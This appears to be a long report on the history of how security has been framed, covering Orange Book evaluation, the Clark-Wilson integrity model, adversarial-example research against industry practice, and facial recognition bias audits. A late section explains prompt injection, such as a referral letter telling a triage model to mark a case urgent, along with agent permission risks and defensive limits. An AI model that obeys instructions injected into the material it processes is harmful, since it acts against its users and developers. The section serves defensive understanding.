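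Information could also leak through covert channels, which are paths that the model did not cover. Suppose a top secret program can read an unclassified file that an uncleared program can change, and the computer blocks changes to any file while someone is reading it. The top secret program can signal a 1 by reading the file and a 0 by leaving it alone. The uncleared program learns each digit by trying to change the file and seeing whether the change is blocked. Designers found that they could slow such channels but not remove them all, because users of a shared machine have to share some of its resources.

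### The split inside the NSA

By the late 1970s the Defense Department needed somebody to judge which systems were secure. The NSA was the obvious candidate, but two groups within it approached security differently. Its communications security staff worked on codes. They kept their methods secret, told manufacturers exactly what to build, and accepted a code if the chance of breaking it was extremely small. Computer security staff had closer ties to universities, where researchers need to publish, and they hoped for proof that nobody could break in. Some of them asked why the details of a provably secure system should be secret.

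Stephen Walker, who directed computer security policy at the Pentagon, preferred the open approach. He wanted companies to build security into ordinary products and a government centre to evaluate them, possibly at the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, Walker explained this to the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, in August 1980. Inman pounded the desk and threatened to go to the president, then offered to host the centre at the NSA and keep it separate from communications security. Walker did not know that Inman had already agreed to this with Walker's boss.

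The centre opened in 1981 with Schell as deputy director. It lost its independence as the NSA merged the two fields in 1985 and absorbed the centre's research and evaluation work in 1990. This was a contest over jurisdiction of the kind Abbott describes. The two groups disagreed about openness and proof, but both mainly wanted to protect secrets. A centre at the Bureau of Standards might have paid more attention to banks and civilian agencies.

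### The Orange Book and its results

The centre published its evaluation criteria in August 1983, and the Defense Department made them an official standard in December 1985. People called the ​standard the Orange Book because of its cover. It sorted products into classes, with D for those that did not qualify for a higher class. Lipner counts the evaluations that vendors completed between 1984 and 1998, some of which covered new versions of the same product.

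| Class | Main addition at this level | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can control access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Records of what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels and mandatory rules based on them | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security model and a search for covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | A simpler core, with a convincing argument that its design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification that the design fits the model | 4 |

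Even class A1 required proof only for a system's design, not for its code, because verifying code took too much skilled labor. MacKenzie and Pottinger cite a 1987 estimate, based on one of the few projects that had verified its code, that highly trained specialists could verify two to six lines per working day. At that rate, one person would need about 33 to 100 years to verify a system of 50,000 lines, and probably fewer than 200 people had the skills to do the work.

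Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who had built a leading program for proving theorems, called the compromise a "travesty of mathematical proof" because code can depart from a verified design. Peter Neumann of SRI defended it, arguing that proofs about code were worthless if the specification was wrong, and that the manufacturer would have moved on to a later version by the time anyone had verified a whole system.

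Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure communications processor, became the first A1 system in 1985. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and did not break even. When it later considered new hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would expand the market by at most 5% compared with B3, so the company did no more formal verification.

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) went further but never sold its system. It conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a research prototype by 1984, but did not begin full testing with outside users until late 1989. The kernel had grown to almost 50,000 statements, compared with the 1,000 instructions of MITRE's demonstration. DEC cancelled it in 1990. Steven Lipner, the manager who made that decision, had sat on the Anderson panel 18 years earlier. He judged that there were too few buyers, though some of the engineers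 disagreed.

### Clark and Wilson's reply from accounting

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney defined security differently in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (April 1987). They argued that for businesses that use computers to manage their operations and assets, "the primary security concern is data integrity". For example, a company can more easily survive a rival learning its stock levels than an employee recording stock that does not exist.

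Accountants had dealt with fraud and error long before computers, and Clark and Wilson borrowed two of their methods. The first is the well-formed transaction, in which people can change data only through procedures that keep the records consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk who records a payment must enter it in two accounts, and an auditor can check that the accounts balance. The second is separation of duties, which divides a task so that no single person can complete a fraud. The person who orders goods should not also confirm their arrival and approve the payment.

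These methods limit what the payroll clerk can do. Nobody can edit a salary directly in the payroll file, whatever their clearance. The clerk has to use an approved program, which accepts a raise only with a manager's authorisation, updates the salary and the department's total together, and records who made the change. The clerk cannot authorise raises, and the person who certifies the program cannot use it. An auditor then checks the payroll against the staff who actually work there. A dishonest clerk could still commit fraud with another employee's help, but not alone.

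In the military model, access depends on how a person's security level compares with a file's, while in Clark and Wilson's model it depends on which person may use which program on which data. They concluded that security levels were not enough to express integrity and that an organisation would need separate mechanisms for secrecy and integrity.

The paper quickly influenced researchers. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes a meeting held in response that October. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides, credits the paper with shifting the field's attention from military rules to other kinds of access control. But by then the Orange Book had been an official standard for more than a year, and manufacturers had spent years building products to meet it.

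### What the secrecy frame explains

The emphasis on secrecy had the most influence on what researchers built. The Pentagon paid for a definition of security that matched its system of clearances, its contractors tried to prove that computers met that definition, and the government then graded commercial products against it. The Pentagon's needs explain this priority better than the researchers' training in mathematics, physics and computer science, which did not require them to put secrecy first. Secrecy was also easier to formalize because the military already had written rules about who could read what, and these were easy to turn into mathematics. Integrity was harder because, for example, whether a payroll entry is correct depends on facts about a particular business.

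Secrecy explains why the products failed to sell in the commercial market, but it is less useful for explaining why military customers bought few of them. Banks had no clearance levels, so they had little use for the labels that distinguished classes B and A, and mostly wanted the features of class C. Military customers did have clearances. But according to a Honeywell manager whom MacKenzie and Pottinger quote, government agencies asked for strong security in their requests for proposals and then waived or weakened the requirement. Schaefer could not even persuade most managers at the evaluation centre to use the products it had approved.

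Several other causes therefore have to carry part of the explanation:

- Evaluation was slow. The NSA's centre took five years over Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network. Schaefer admits that the authors of the Orange Book often disagreed about what their own words meant, and decisions about wording could take months or years. Evaluators' interpretations also tended to add requirements, which left manufacturers unsure what they had to build.
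- Technology changed. By the time DEC's kernel was nearly ready, many customers had moved from shared computers to workstations. The kernel also lacked support for Ethernet, a standard way to connect computers, because DEC had left it out to save time.
- Export controls cut off foreign buyers. DEC's engineers expected the rules for B3 and A1 operating systems to interfere with sales even to close NATO allies.
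- Defence budgets shrank after the Cold War, but this came too late to explain the weak sales of the 1980s.

The most convincing explanation for why Americans bought so few A1 systems is that high security made products late and expensive, so few customers bought them, and the small market kept prices high. Export controls cannot explain the low sales within the United States. Slow evaluation is a less convincing explanation because it also affected class C2, where vendors still completed 32 evaluations. However, C2 was easier to reach, and from 1987 a government policy required agencies that handled national security information to use it.

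Lipner and Schaefer both took part in these events but draw opposite lessons from them. Lipner calls mandatory security a blind alley that wasted researchers' effort, which also fits the decision to cancel DEC's kernel. Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book, still defends its strict classes and blames the industry for selling software that would not have met them. Both say that evaluation was slow and demand was weak, and their agreement makes those two points more credible.

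### Integrity and networks as neglected risks

Integrity comes close to meeting this report's definition of a neglected risk. Ware's task force mentioned it in 1970 and MITRE researchers modelled it, but it received much less money and authority than secrecy. It mattered to banks throughout the period. Schaefer points out that the Orange Book's access rules would not stop a virus from spreading among users with the same clearance. Later research on attacks that alter a machine learning model's data or inputs is also largely about integrity. However, the Pentagon had not taken on the job of protecting banks, so it neglected their needs only in the sense that it dominated the funding for everyone.

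Networks are a weaker example because network projects, including Autodin II and Blacker, did receive funding. The Anderson panel predicted in 1972 that computers would become almost free and that people would connect them. The Orange Book nevertheless dealt mainly with single machines, and its model was hard to apply to a network, where it is not always clear what counts as a subject or an object. In 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT still applied only to computers with no network connection and no working floppy drive.

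### What the funding built

Military funding produced lasting tools as well as unsold products. It supported the Boyer–Moore theorem prover, which automated parts of mathematical proofs; Gypsy, a system for verifying programs; and methods of tracing how information flows through a design. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, security was the leading early use of formal verification, especially in the United States, before safety-critical systems such as aircraft took over. Government support could also burden developers, who had to convert approved verification tools to run on the evaluation centre's ageing computer system. Export controls then restricted who could use the tools. File-access controls and logs of users' actions became common in ordinary products, although Lipner doubts that the Orange Book deserves much of the credit.

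Formal verification has since revived, according to Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*, after decades in which it had a reputation for taking too long and requiring a doctorate. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme showed that formal verification could protect real military systems, according to CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* describes a newer DARPA programme that aims to make formal methods accessible to ordinary engineers. Amazon uses them for cloud security, and The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* discusses combining them with AI.

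As of 2026, AI models can write proofs that a computer checks, which eases the shortage of specialists that held back the Orange Book. People still have to decide what to prove. A payroll system could be proved to obey Bell and LaPadula's two rules and still let the clerk change the payroll, because those rules protect only secrecy.

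## Adversarial examples in machine learning and in security practice, 2013 to 2026

Research on attacks against machine learning repeated part of the Orange Book's history. Academic researchers defined security precisely enough to measure it and sometimes prove it, and people who worked with real systems replied that most attackers used simpler methods.

An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a machine learning model to make a mistake. Spammers were writing such inputs to get past email filters long before the term became popular. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image-recognition network mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that people usually saw no difference. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) describes the many papers that followed, most of which had little connection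 with the older work on spam and malware.

### An attack as an optimisation problem

Researchers train a model to make its loss, or error, as small as possible. An attacker can do the opposite, changing the input to make the loss as large as possible. For a picture x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here the norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the rules allow. Researchers use several norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels changed. To score a defence, researchers attack many test pictures this way and report the share the model still labels correctly.

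A simple linear model shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose a program multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.01 darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. Every change then pushes the score down, and the total shift is:

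10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

A picture that scored 0.8 no longer counts as a stop sign, although no pixel changed by more than 1% of its range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.01 if every weight has a size of 0.01.

Although neural networks are not linear, an attacker who knows a network's internals can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's value, make a small change, and repeat. The calculation uses the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the input.

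The definition suited machine learning research. It is exact, so two laboratories can test the same defence and compare results. Nobody has to check what the altered pictures show, because a small enough change should not turn a stop sign into anything else. The definition also allows proofs. In the linear example, no permitted change can move the score by more than 1, so any picture that scores above 1 is certain to keep its label. Researchers later proved similar guarantees for some neural networks.

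Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy proposed the measure as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that solutions would also work elsewhere. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions did not seem to protect models against other kinds of change.

Even for the toy problem, robustness turned out to be hard to measure. Finding the worst permitted change is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case, so researchers usually run the best attack they have and measure the damage. If that attack is weak, the defence looks stronger than it is, a problem the Air Force's tiger teams also had. By 2018, Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner and Anish Athalye had shown that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their designers had reported.

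### The security objection

Gilmer and colleagues worked at Google Brain and Princeton, and Goodfellow was one of them, so this objection came partly from people who had built the field. They argued that papers on defences claimed to improve security without describing a realistic attacker. They listed five kinds of attacker, according to what each one can submit:

- **Indistinguishable change.** The attacker receives an input and has to alter it so that nobody can see the difference.
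- **Content-preserving change.** The attacker can alter the input visibly but has to keep its content. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video, because the viewers want the stream to succeed.
- **Non-suspicious input.** Anything that looks ordinary to a person will do, such as a disguise that gets a banned visitor past both a face-recognition camera and the guards.
- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker can create any input that still does its job. Spam has to carry its advertisement, for example, and malware has to run.
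- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker can submit anything at all. A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera whatever might unlock it.

Gilmer and colleagues found the usual academic rules in well over fifty papers. Those rules come closest to the first kind, but the researchers could not find a convincing real case that required it. Norms are also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see but counts as a large change in any of the usual norms.

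A common example in research on adversarial examples was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway.

Suppose two attackers face a classifier that gets 1% of ordinary pictures wrong. The first is given a single picture and can change each pixel by at most ε. The second can submit anything, and sends ordinary pictures until the classifier makes a mistake. That takes 1/0.01 = 100 tries on average, and the chance of at least one mistake in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A defence that stops the first attacker completely but raises the ordinary error rate to 2% would help the second, who would then need only 50 tries on average. Many of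 the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed did raise the error rate. Random tries work only if any mistake serves the attacker's purpose and the system lets the attacker keep trying.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading defence for a program that reads handwritten digits. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it under the ℓ∞ limit on how much each pixel can change. When Gilmer and colleagues allowed changes of any size to the background pixels, which left the digits readable, the defence failed on every picture. Drawing a straight line across the picture at a random angle also defeated it, after a median of six tries.

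Goodfellow disagreed with the other authors' view that a model with more errors should generally be easier to attack, arguing that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The right balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness would also depend on how often attackers appear. In one comparison, a robust model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

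### What attackers did to deployed systems

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four top security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% used images and 80% ran experiments on benchmarks. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, which are everyday problems for security staff. Since all the papers came from security conferences, academic security researchers had evidently adopted many of the habits of machine learning researchers. The gap was therefore at least as much between universities and companies as between the two professions.

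To find out what real attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had blurred or cropped logos and had restyled or omitted company names. None of this required computing a gradient, though the researchers could not prove how any particular page was made. The sample also leaves out pages that fooled the detector completely, which may include very sophisticated attacks, because the detector would not have marked them as uncertain.

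The same paper describes how Facebook fights spam. A post has to pass checks for automated behaviour, for fake or stolen accounts and for unusual activity before a model evaluates its content. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which check caught it. These layers also hinder the attacker who needs 100 random tries, because the first check is for repeated automated requests. Facebook can hinder attackers this way without making its content model more robust.

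Microsoft gave Evtimov, Cui and colleagues full access to machine learning systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), they too found that simple attacks were more likely than those studied in academic research and just as hard to stop. Weaknesses often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so improving each model would not have fixed them. Even with complete knowledge of a system, attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt. The researchers therefore suggested that systems stop accepting inputs after several suspicious ones.

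Robust models are also more expensive and less accurate. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) calculated that a robust model is worthwhile for a company only if it loses less than A × p in accuracy, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of its inputs that are attacks. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate.

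This calculation leaves out the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing for a robust model. It also assumes that a successful attack costs no more than an ordinary mistake. If an attack costs ten times as much, the same method justifies using a robust model that is almost nine percentage points less accurate. A bank that could lose a large loan to a fraudster might therefore want a robust model even though most companies would not.

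### What practitioners know and fear

Several studies have asked people in industry about these attacks. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft, speaking at each to a machine learning developer and someone responsible for security. Ten organisations most feared poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model. Two chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial examples made from physical objects. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning stood out because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post offensive messages. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models.

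Many of the security analysts in these interviews assumed that popular machine learning libraries were already protected against such attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues think this assumption came from the analysts' experience with traditional software, where they expected large companies to test code before releasing it. If so, security training, which is supposed to teach people to look for threats, made the analysts overconfident about an unfamiliar technology.

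Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, give the closest view of the machine learning side. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through a freelancing website without mention of security. Nearly half did not know about attacks on machine learning models, and all but one had no defence in place. Several saw machine learning and security as unrelated, and one called computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Only a defence contractor had a different attitude, and reported seeing such attacks "all the time".

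Mink and colleagues' interviews also point to causes other than training. Clients and managers rarely asked for defences, machine learning and security teams seldom talked to each other, and it was often unclear who was responsible for protecting a model. Someone who understood the threat could still have lacked the time or authority to deal with it. The sample was small and leaned towards young men, and the researchers do not claim it represents the industry.

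Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that attacks on models happen, but that respondents seemed more worried about ordinary security problems such as access control. Those who said they knew more about attacks on machine learning were also more concerned about them.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) later surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asking what outsiders could see and change, and compared the answers with what researchers assume about six types of attack. All six were possible in some companies, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than practitioners reported. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders the access needed for an attack that uses the model's internals, compared with 34.6% for attacks that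 need no access to the model itself.

Companies also tended to allow outsiders either very few queries or an unlimited number. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that most of the published attacks in the comparison needed. These figures describe opportunities for attack, but Grosse and colleagues did not test whether an attack would have succeeded.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) tried to link concern about attacks directly to professional background in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They surveyed 12 professionals and separately gave students at Carnegie Mellon University hacking exercises based on poisoned data. Among the professionals, education or work experience in security was associated with greater concern, but a background in machine learning was not.

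These results are weak evidence that the professions differ. The result for work experience in security was just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.035) and the one for machine learning was just outside it (p = 0.056), but with 12 people that difference means little. Nine of them had worked in security and ten in machine learning, so at least seven had done both. Some had also volunteered at a conference for women in cybersecurity, where concern about attacks may be higher than usual.

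### DARPA's funding

Military funding supported both the academic approach and the criticism of it. When DARPA (2019) announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme, it used the example of a self-driving car that mistakes an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. About seven months earlier, Gilmer and colleagues had criticised stop-sign attacks as an unrealistic threat.

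DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, takes up much of the security objection. It sets out a 48-month programme whose threat model covers far more than small changes to images. Attackers might manipulate a system's inputs during training or use, and might have full knowledge of the model, only the ability to query it, or no access at all. They might alter a digital image or put stickers on a real sign. DARPA noted that the leading defence worked only against changes of a limited size under one chosen metric, and that researchers often tested robustness with simple measures that had little to do with security. It wanted tests based on realistic scenarios.

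However, research teams had to use published attacks and could not develop new ones for the programme. This limited the tests to what academics had already studied, although the call allowed for changes if there were too few published attacks.

Much of the work went to machine learning researchers. UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* describes one award to a University of Maryland team, which aimed, among other things, to prove mathematically that certain attacks could not succeed. Intel led another team with Georgia Tech under a four-year, multimillion-dollar contract. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending. For comparison, DARPA had invested more than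 $2 billion since 2018 in its wider AI Next campaign.

DARPA (2021) released a testbed, datasets and tools from its GARD programme for other researchers to evaluate defences. It later passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said in 2024 that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences, but the transfer of tools does not show that military systems became harder to fool.

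DARPA's next programme put more weight on testing whole systems. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes plans for an AI red team that will look for vulnerabilities in equipment such as uncrewed ground and air vehicles. Such a team can find a badly placed sensor or an unprotected radio link as well as a weak model.

### The case for studying the worst case

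Researchers who assume a powerful attacker have good reasons. Attackers improve, and a company that relies on keeping its model secret has little protection if somebody steals it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can rule out skilled attackers later targeting models that only amateurs attack now. Bernard Peters took a similar view of users' programs in 1967.

The small number of known attacks is also weak evidence that attacks are rare. Most interviewees in Mink and colleagues' study had no way to notice an attack, and none reported monitoring their models for attacks. Mink and colleagues also cite known cases, including criminals who fooled a facial recognition system to impersonate people in financial transactions.

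Work on small changes to inputs has scientific value apart from security. It showed that networks with excellent test scores can depend on patterns that people do not see, which ordinary testing had not revealed. Evtimov and colleagues think that repeated rounds of attack and defence produced valuable insights into machine learning, but that the defences did little for real systems. Gilmer and colleagues suggested that researchers present such work as a contribution to machine learning and stop claiming that it improves security.

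In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues object that the field applies its worst-case standard unevenly. Reviewers expect a defence to resist an attacker who knows everything about it, but they accept attacks that depend on unlikely access. One example is a published attack on software that looks for suspicious access to patients' records. The attacker is a nurse or doctor who knows the details of the detection model and at least 30% of the hospital's access log. In the study's data, that is almost 25,000 requests a week. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who worked every day would see about 140. A technician could get the whole log, but could probably bypass the software too.

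They also note that all 31 defences against this type of attack in a widely used IBM library either filter the model's inputs or change the model. None tries to catch attackers earlier, while they are sending odd queries to learn how the model behaves. Eykholt and colleagues found that simple monitoring could detect the queries that existing attacks make, though monitoring may not work in every application.

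### Why the gap lasted

Professional training explains part of the gap between research and practice, since some machine learning staff thought security had nothing to do with their work. But people did not always keep the view they started with. Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt, Tadayoshi Kohno and Amir Rahmati helped write a well-known study of altered stop signs. Evtimov and Kohno later worked on the critique based on Microsoft's systems, and Eykholt and Rahmati on the critique of lenient standards for attacks. Working with deployed systems may have changed their minds. Or they may have had doubts from the start, because the changes to their stop signs were large and visible, while the usual rules allowed only small ones.

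Access and convenience better explain why the small-change definition lasted. Anyone can download pictures and compare a new defence with earlier ones, but few academics can study a company's fraud detector, and companies have reason to keep how it works secret. Only 20% of the papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed included experiments on real systems. University security researchers face the same obstacle as machine learning researchers, which would explain why papers at security conferences looked so similar to machine learning papers.

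Companies had little reason to buy expensive defences while attackers could still succeed by blurring logos. The head of AI at the security company Sophos asked in 2022 why anyone should give adversarial examples priority when so many attacks of more common kinds already got through. A machine learning researcher in the same job might well have made the same economic argument.

Simple attacks were a neglected risk in academic research. Gilmer and colleagues warned about them in 2018, but most later papers still concentrated on images and benchmarks. Email providers and social networks, by contrast, had been fighting such attacks for years with their own staff and money.

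### Language models and prompt injection

Language models made the small-change definition harder to apply, because text has no obvious ε. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. An attacker may not need to hide the change either, since often nobody reads the text before it reaches the model.

Prompt injection came to dominate the discussion. In this attack, someone places instructions in material that a language model will process, so that the model follows them instead of its developer's or user's wishes. For example, if the hospital's triage software uses a language model to read referral letters, a letter could include a sentence telling the model to treat the case as urgent. The model receives both the hospital's instructions and the letter as text, and it cannot always distinguish which parts it should follow. The letter's writer needs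 no gradient or knowledge of the model's internals, and is much closer to Gilmer and colleagues' content-constrained attacker than to someone who adjusts pixels.

By 2025 and 2026, companies were also connecting language models to email, web browsers and other software, and letting them carry out tasks as agents. The harm from a successful injection depends on what the agent can read and do. If the triage software can only suggest a ranking, a dishonest letter may move one patient up the queue, but the same weakness could expose private data if the software can also send messages and open other patients' records.

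Following security practice, a developer can limit the harm by restricting the agent's permissions, treating outside text as untrusted, and requiring a person to approve risky actions. The approval requirement resembles Clark and Wilson's separation of duties. None of these measures depends on the model resisting every malicious sentence, which developers still could not guarantee in 2026.

Academic methods remain useful. Researchers can use gradients to search for text that defeats a language model's safeguards, and the 18 broken defences are a reason to test any new filter against someone who knows how it works. Eykholt and colleagues asked in 2024 whether the field's failure to produce good defences would extend to language models. It largely has for prompt injection, so developers rely heavily on limiting what a deceived model can do. Such limits can also help when nobody is attacking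 the model, as when AI models entered real systems during tests in 2026.

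## Facial recognition as an accuracy problem and as a surveillance problem, 2018 to 2026

Small changes to images suited academic researchers partly because anyone could measure them, and errors in facial analysis software were also easy to measure. From 2018, researchers showed that commercial programs made far more mistakes about some groups of people than others, and companies responded by reducing those mistakes. Civil liberties campaigners objected that a program that recognised everyone perfectly would let a government track everyone, so better software could not resolve their concern.

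Facial recognition includes two main tasks. Verification compares two photographs to check a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification searches a collection of photographs for a match, as when police look for a suspect among mugshots. Live facial recognition identifies people as they walk past a camera, usually by comparing their faces with a watchlist. Related software predicts a person's sex or age without identifying the person. The best-known study of bias tested this kind of software.

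### The Gender Shades audit

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. Joy Buolamwini was a researcher at MIT, and Timnit Gebru worked for Microsoft's research division.

Buolamwini and Gebru first examined two existing collections of test photographs and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. A program could do badly on darker-skinned people and still score well on such a test. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which they grouped into "lighter" and "darker".

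| Program | Error rate, everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A company that published only the first column could have called its program about 90% accurate. Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the photographs but accounted for at least 61% of each program's errors.

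Poor photographs might have caused the gap, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru separately analysed the portraits from South Africa, which were consistent and included people of many skin types. Microsoft's program made no mistakes there about men or lighter-skinned women, but got 23.8% of darker-skinned women wrong. The researchers warned that skin colour itself might not be the cause, because it could be correlated with face shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the companies' training data. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes other experiments in which skin type alone had very little effect.

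Buolamwini and Gebru were also concerned about policing. They noted that police facial recognition networks included at least 117 million Americans, and that police were more likely to run searches on African Americans. But they defined accountability as reporting error rates for each group and working to close the gaps. They wrote that accountability should also include consent and redress, which their study did not focus on.

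### How the companies responded

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. Security researchers often report software flaws in the same way, giving a company time to respond before they publish.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions. Microsoft had cut the accuracy gap between the groups it classified best and worst from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5, Face++ from 33.7 to 3.6, and IBM from 34.4 to 16.7. The programs had also become more accurate overall.

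The new audit added Amazon and Kairos, which the first had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. This suggests that public naming put useful pressure on the companies named in the first audit. However, Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so they could not tell how much those programs had improved without such pressure.

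The result also depended on how a company counted errors. IBM repeated the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the auditors' 17%. IBM counted only cases in which its program was at least 99% confident. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, Buolamwini said in January 2019 that IBM's improvement showed the problem was a matter of priorities.

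### Varied datasets and error tables

If unrepresentative photographs cause the errors, a more varied collection is the obvious remedy. IBM released one in January 2019. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) wrote that the heart of the problem was "how the systems are trained". They took almost a million faces from Flickr photographs and described each with ten sets of measurements, including skin colour, symmetry and the distances between features.

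IBM's researchers chose Flickr partly because many of its users had licensed their photographs for reuse. But the people in the photographs had not agreed to have their faces measured for facial recognition research. Although IBM was trying to make the software fairer, its use of the photographs gave privacy campaigners another reason to object to the software.

The accuracy frame also influenced government testing. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) reported in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from police, visa, immigration and border records. They also noted that people had widely cited gender classification studies as evidence about facial recognition, which those studies had not tested.

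Recognition software gives two faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. A false negative at a phone's lock screen means the owner has to try again, but a false positive in a police search can lead to an arrest.

Grother and colleagues found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China had low rates for East Asians, which suggests that training data matters. A few very accurate identification algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives, so the problem was avoidable.

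NIST has since published a regularly updated table of how error rates differ between demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false positives can differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, while false negatives depend heavily on lighting and camera angle. A buyer can use the table to choose an algorithm, but not to decide whether police should scan a crowd.

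### The framing trap

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) explain this limit in general terms. They define the framing trap as a failure to model the whole system in which people want fairness. They use "frame" more narrowly than Entman does, to mean the boundary a researcher draws around the thing under study. A researcher can study only the model, the model and its data, or also the people and institutions that use the model.

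Their example is software that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date. Its designers might guarantee that racial differences in its recommendations stay below some limit. But judges decide whom to release, and they sometimes overrule the software. If they do so more often for one group, the guarantee does not apply to who goes to jail.

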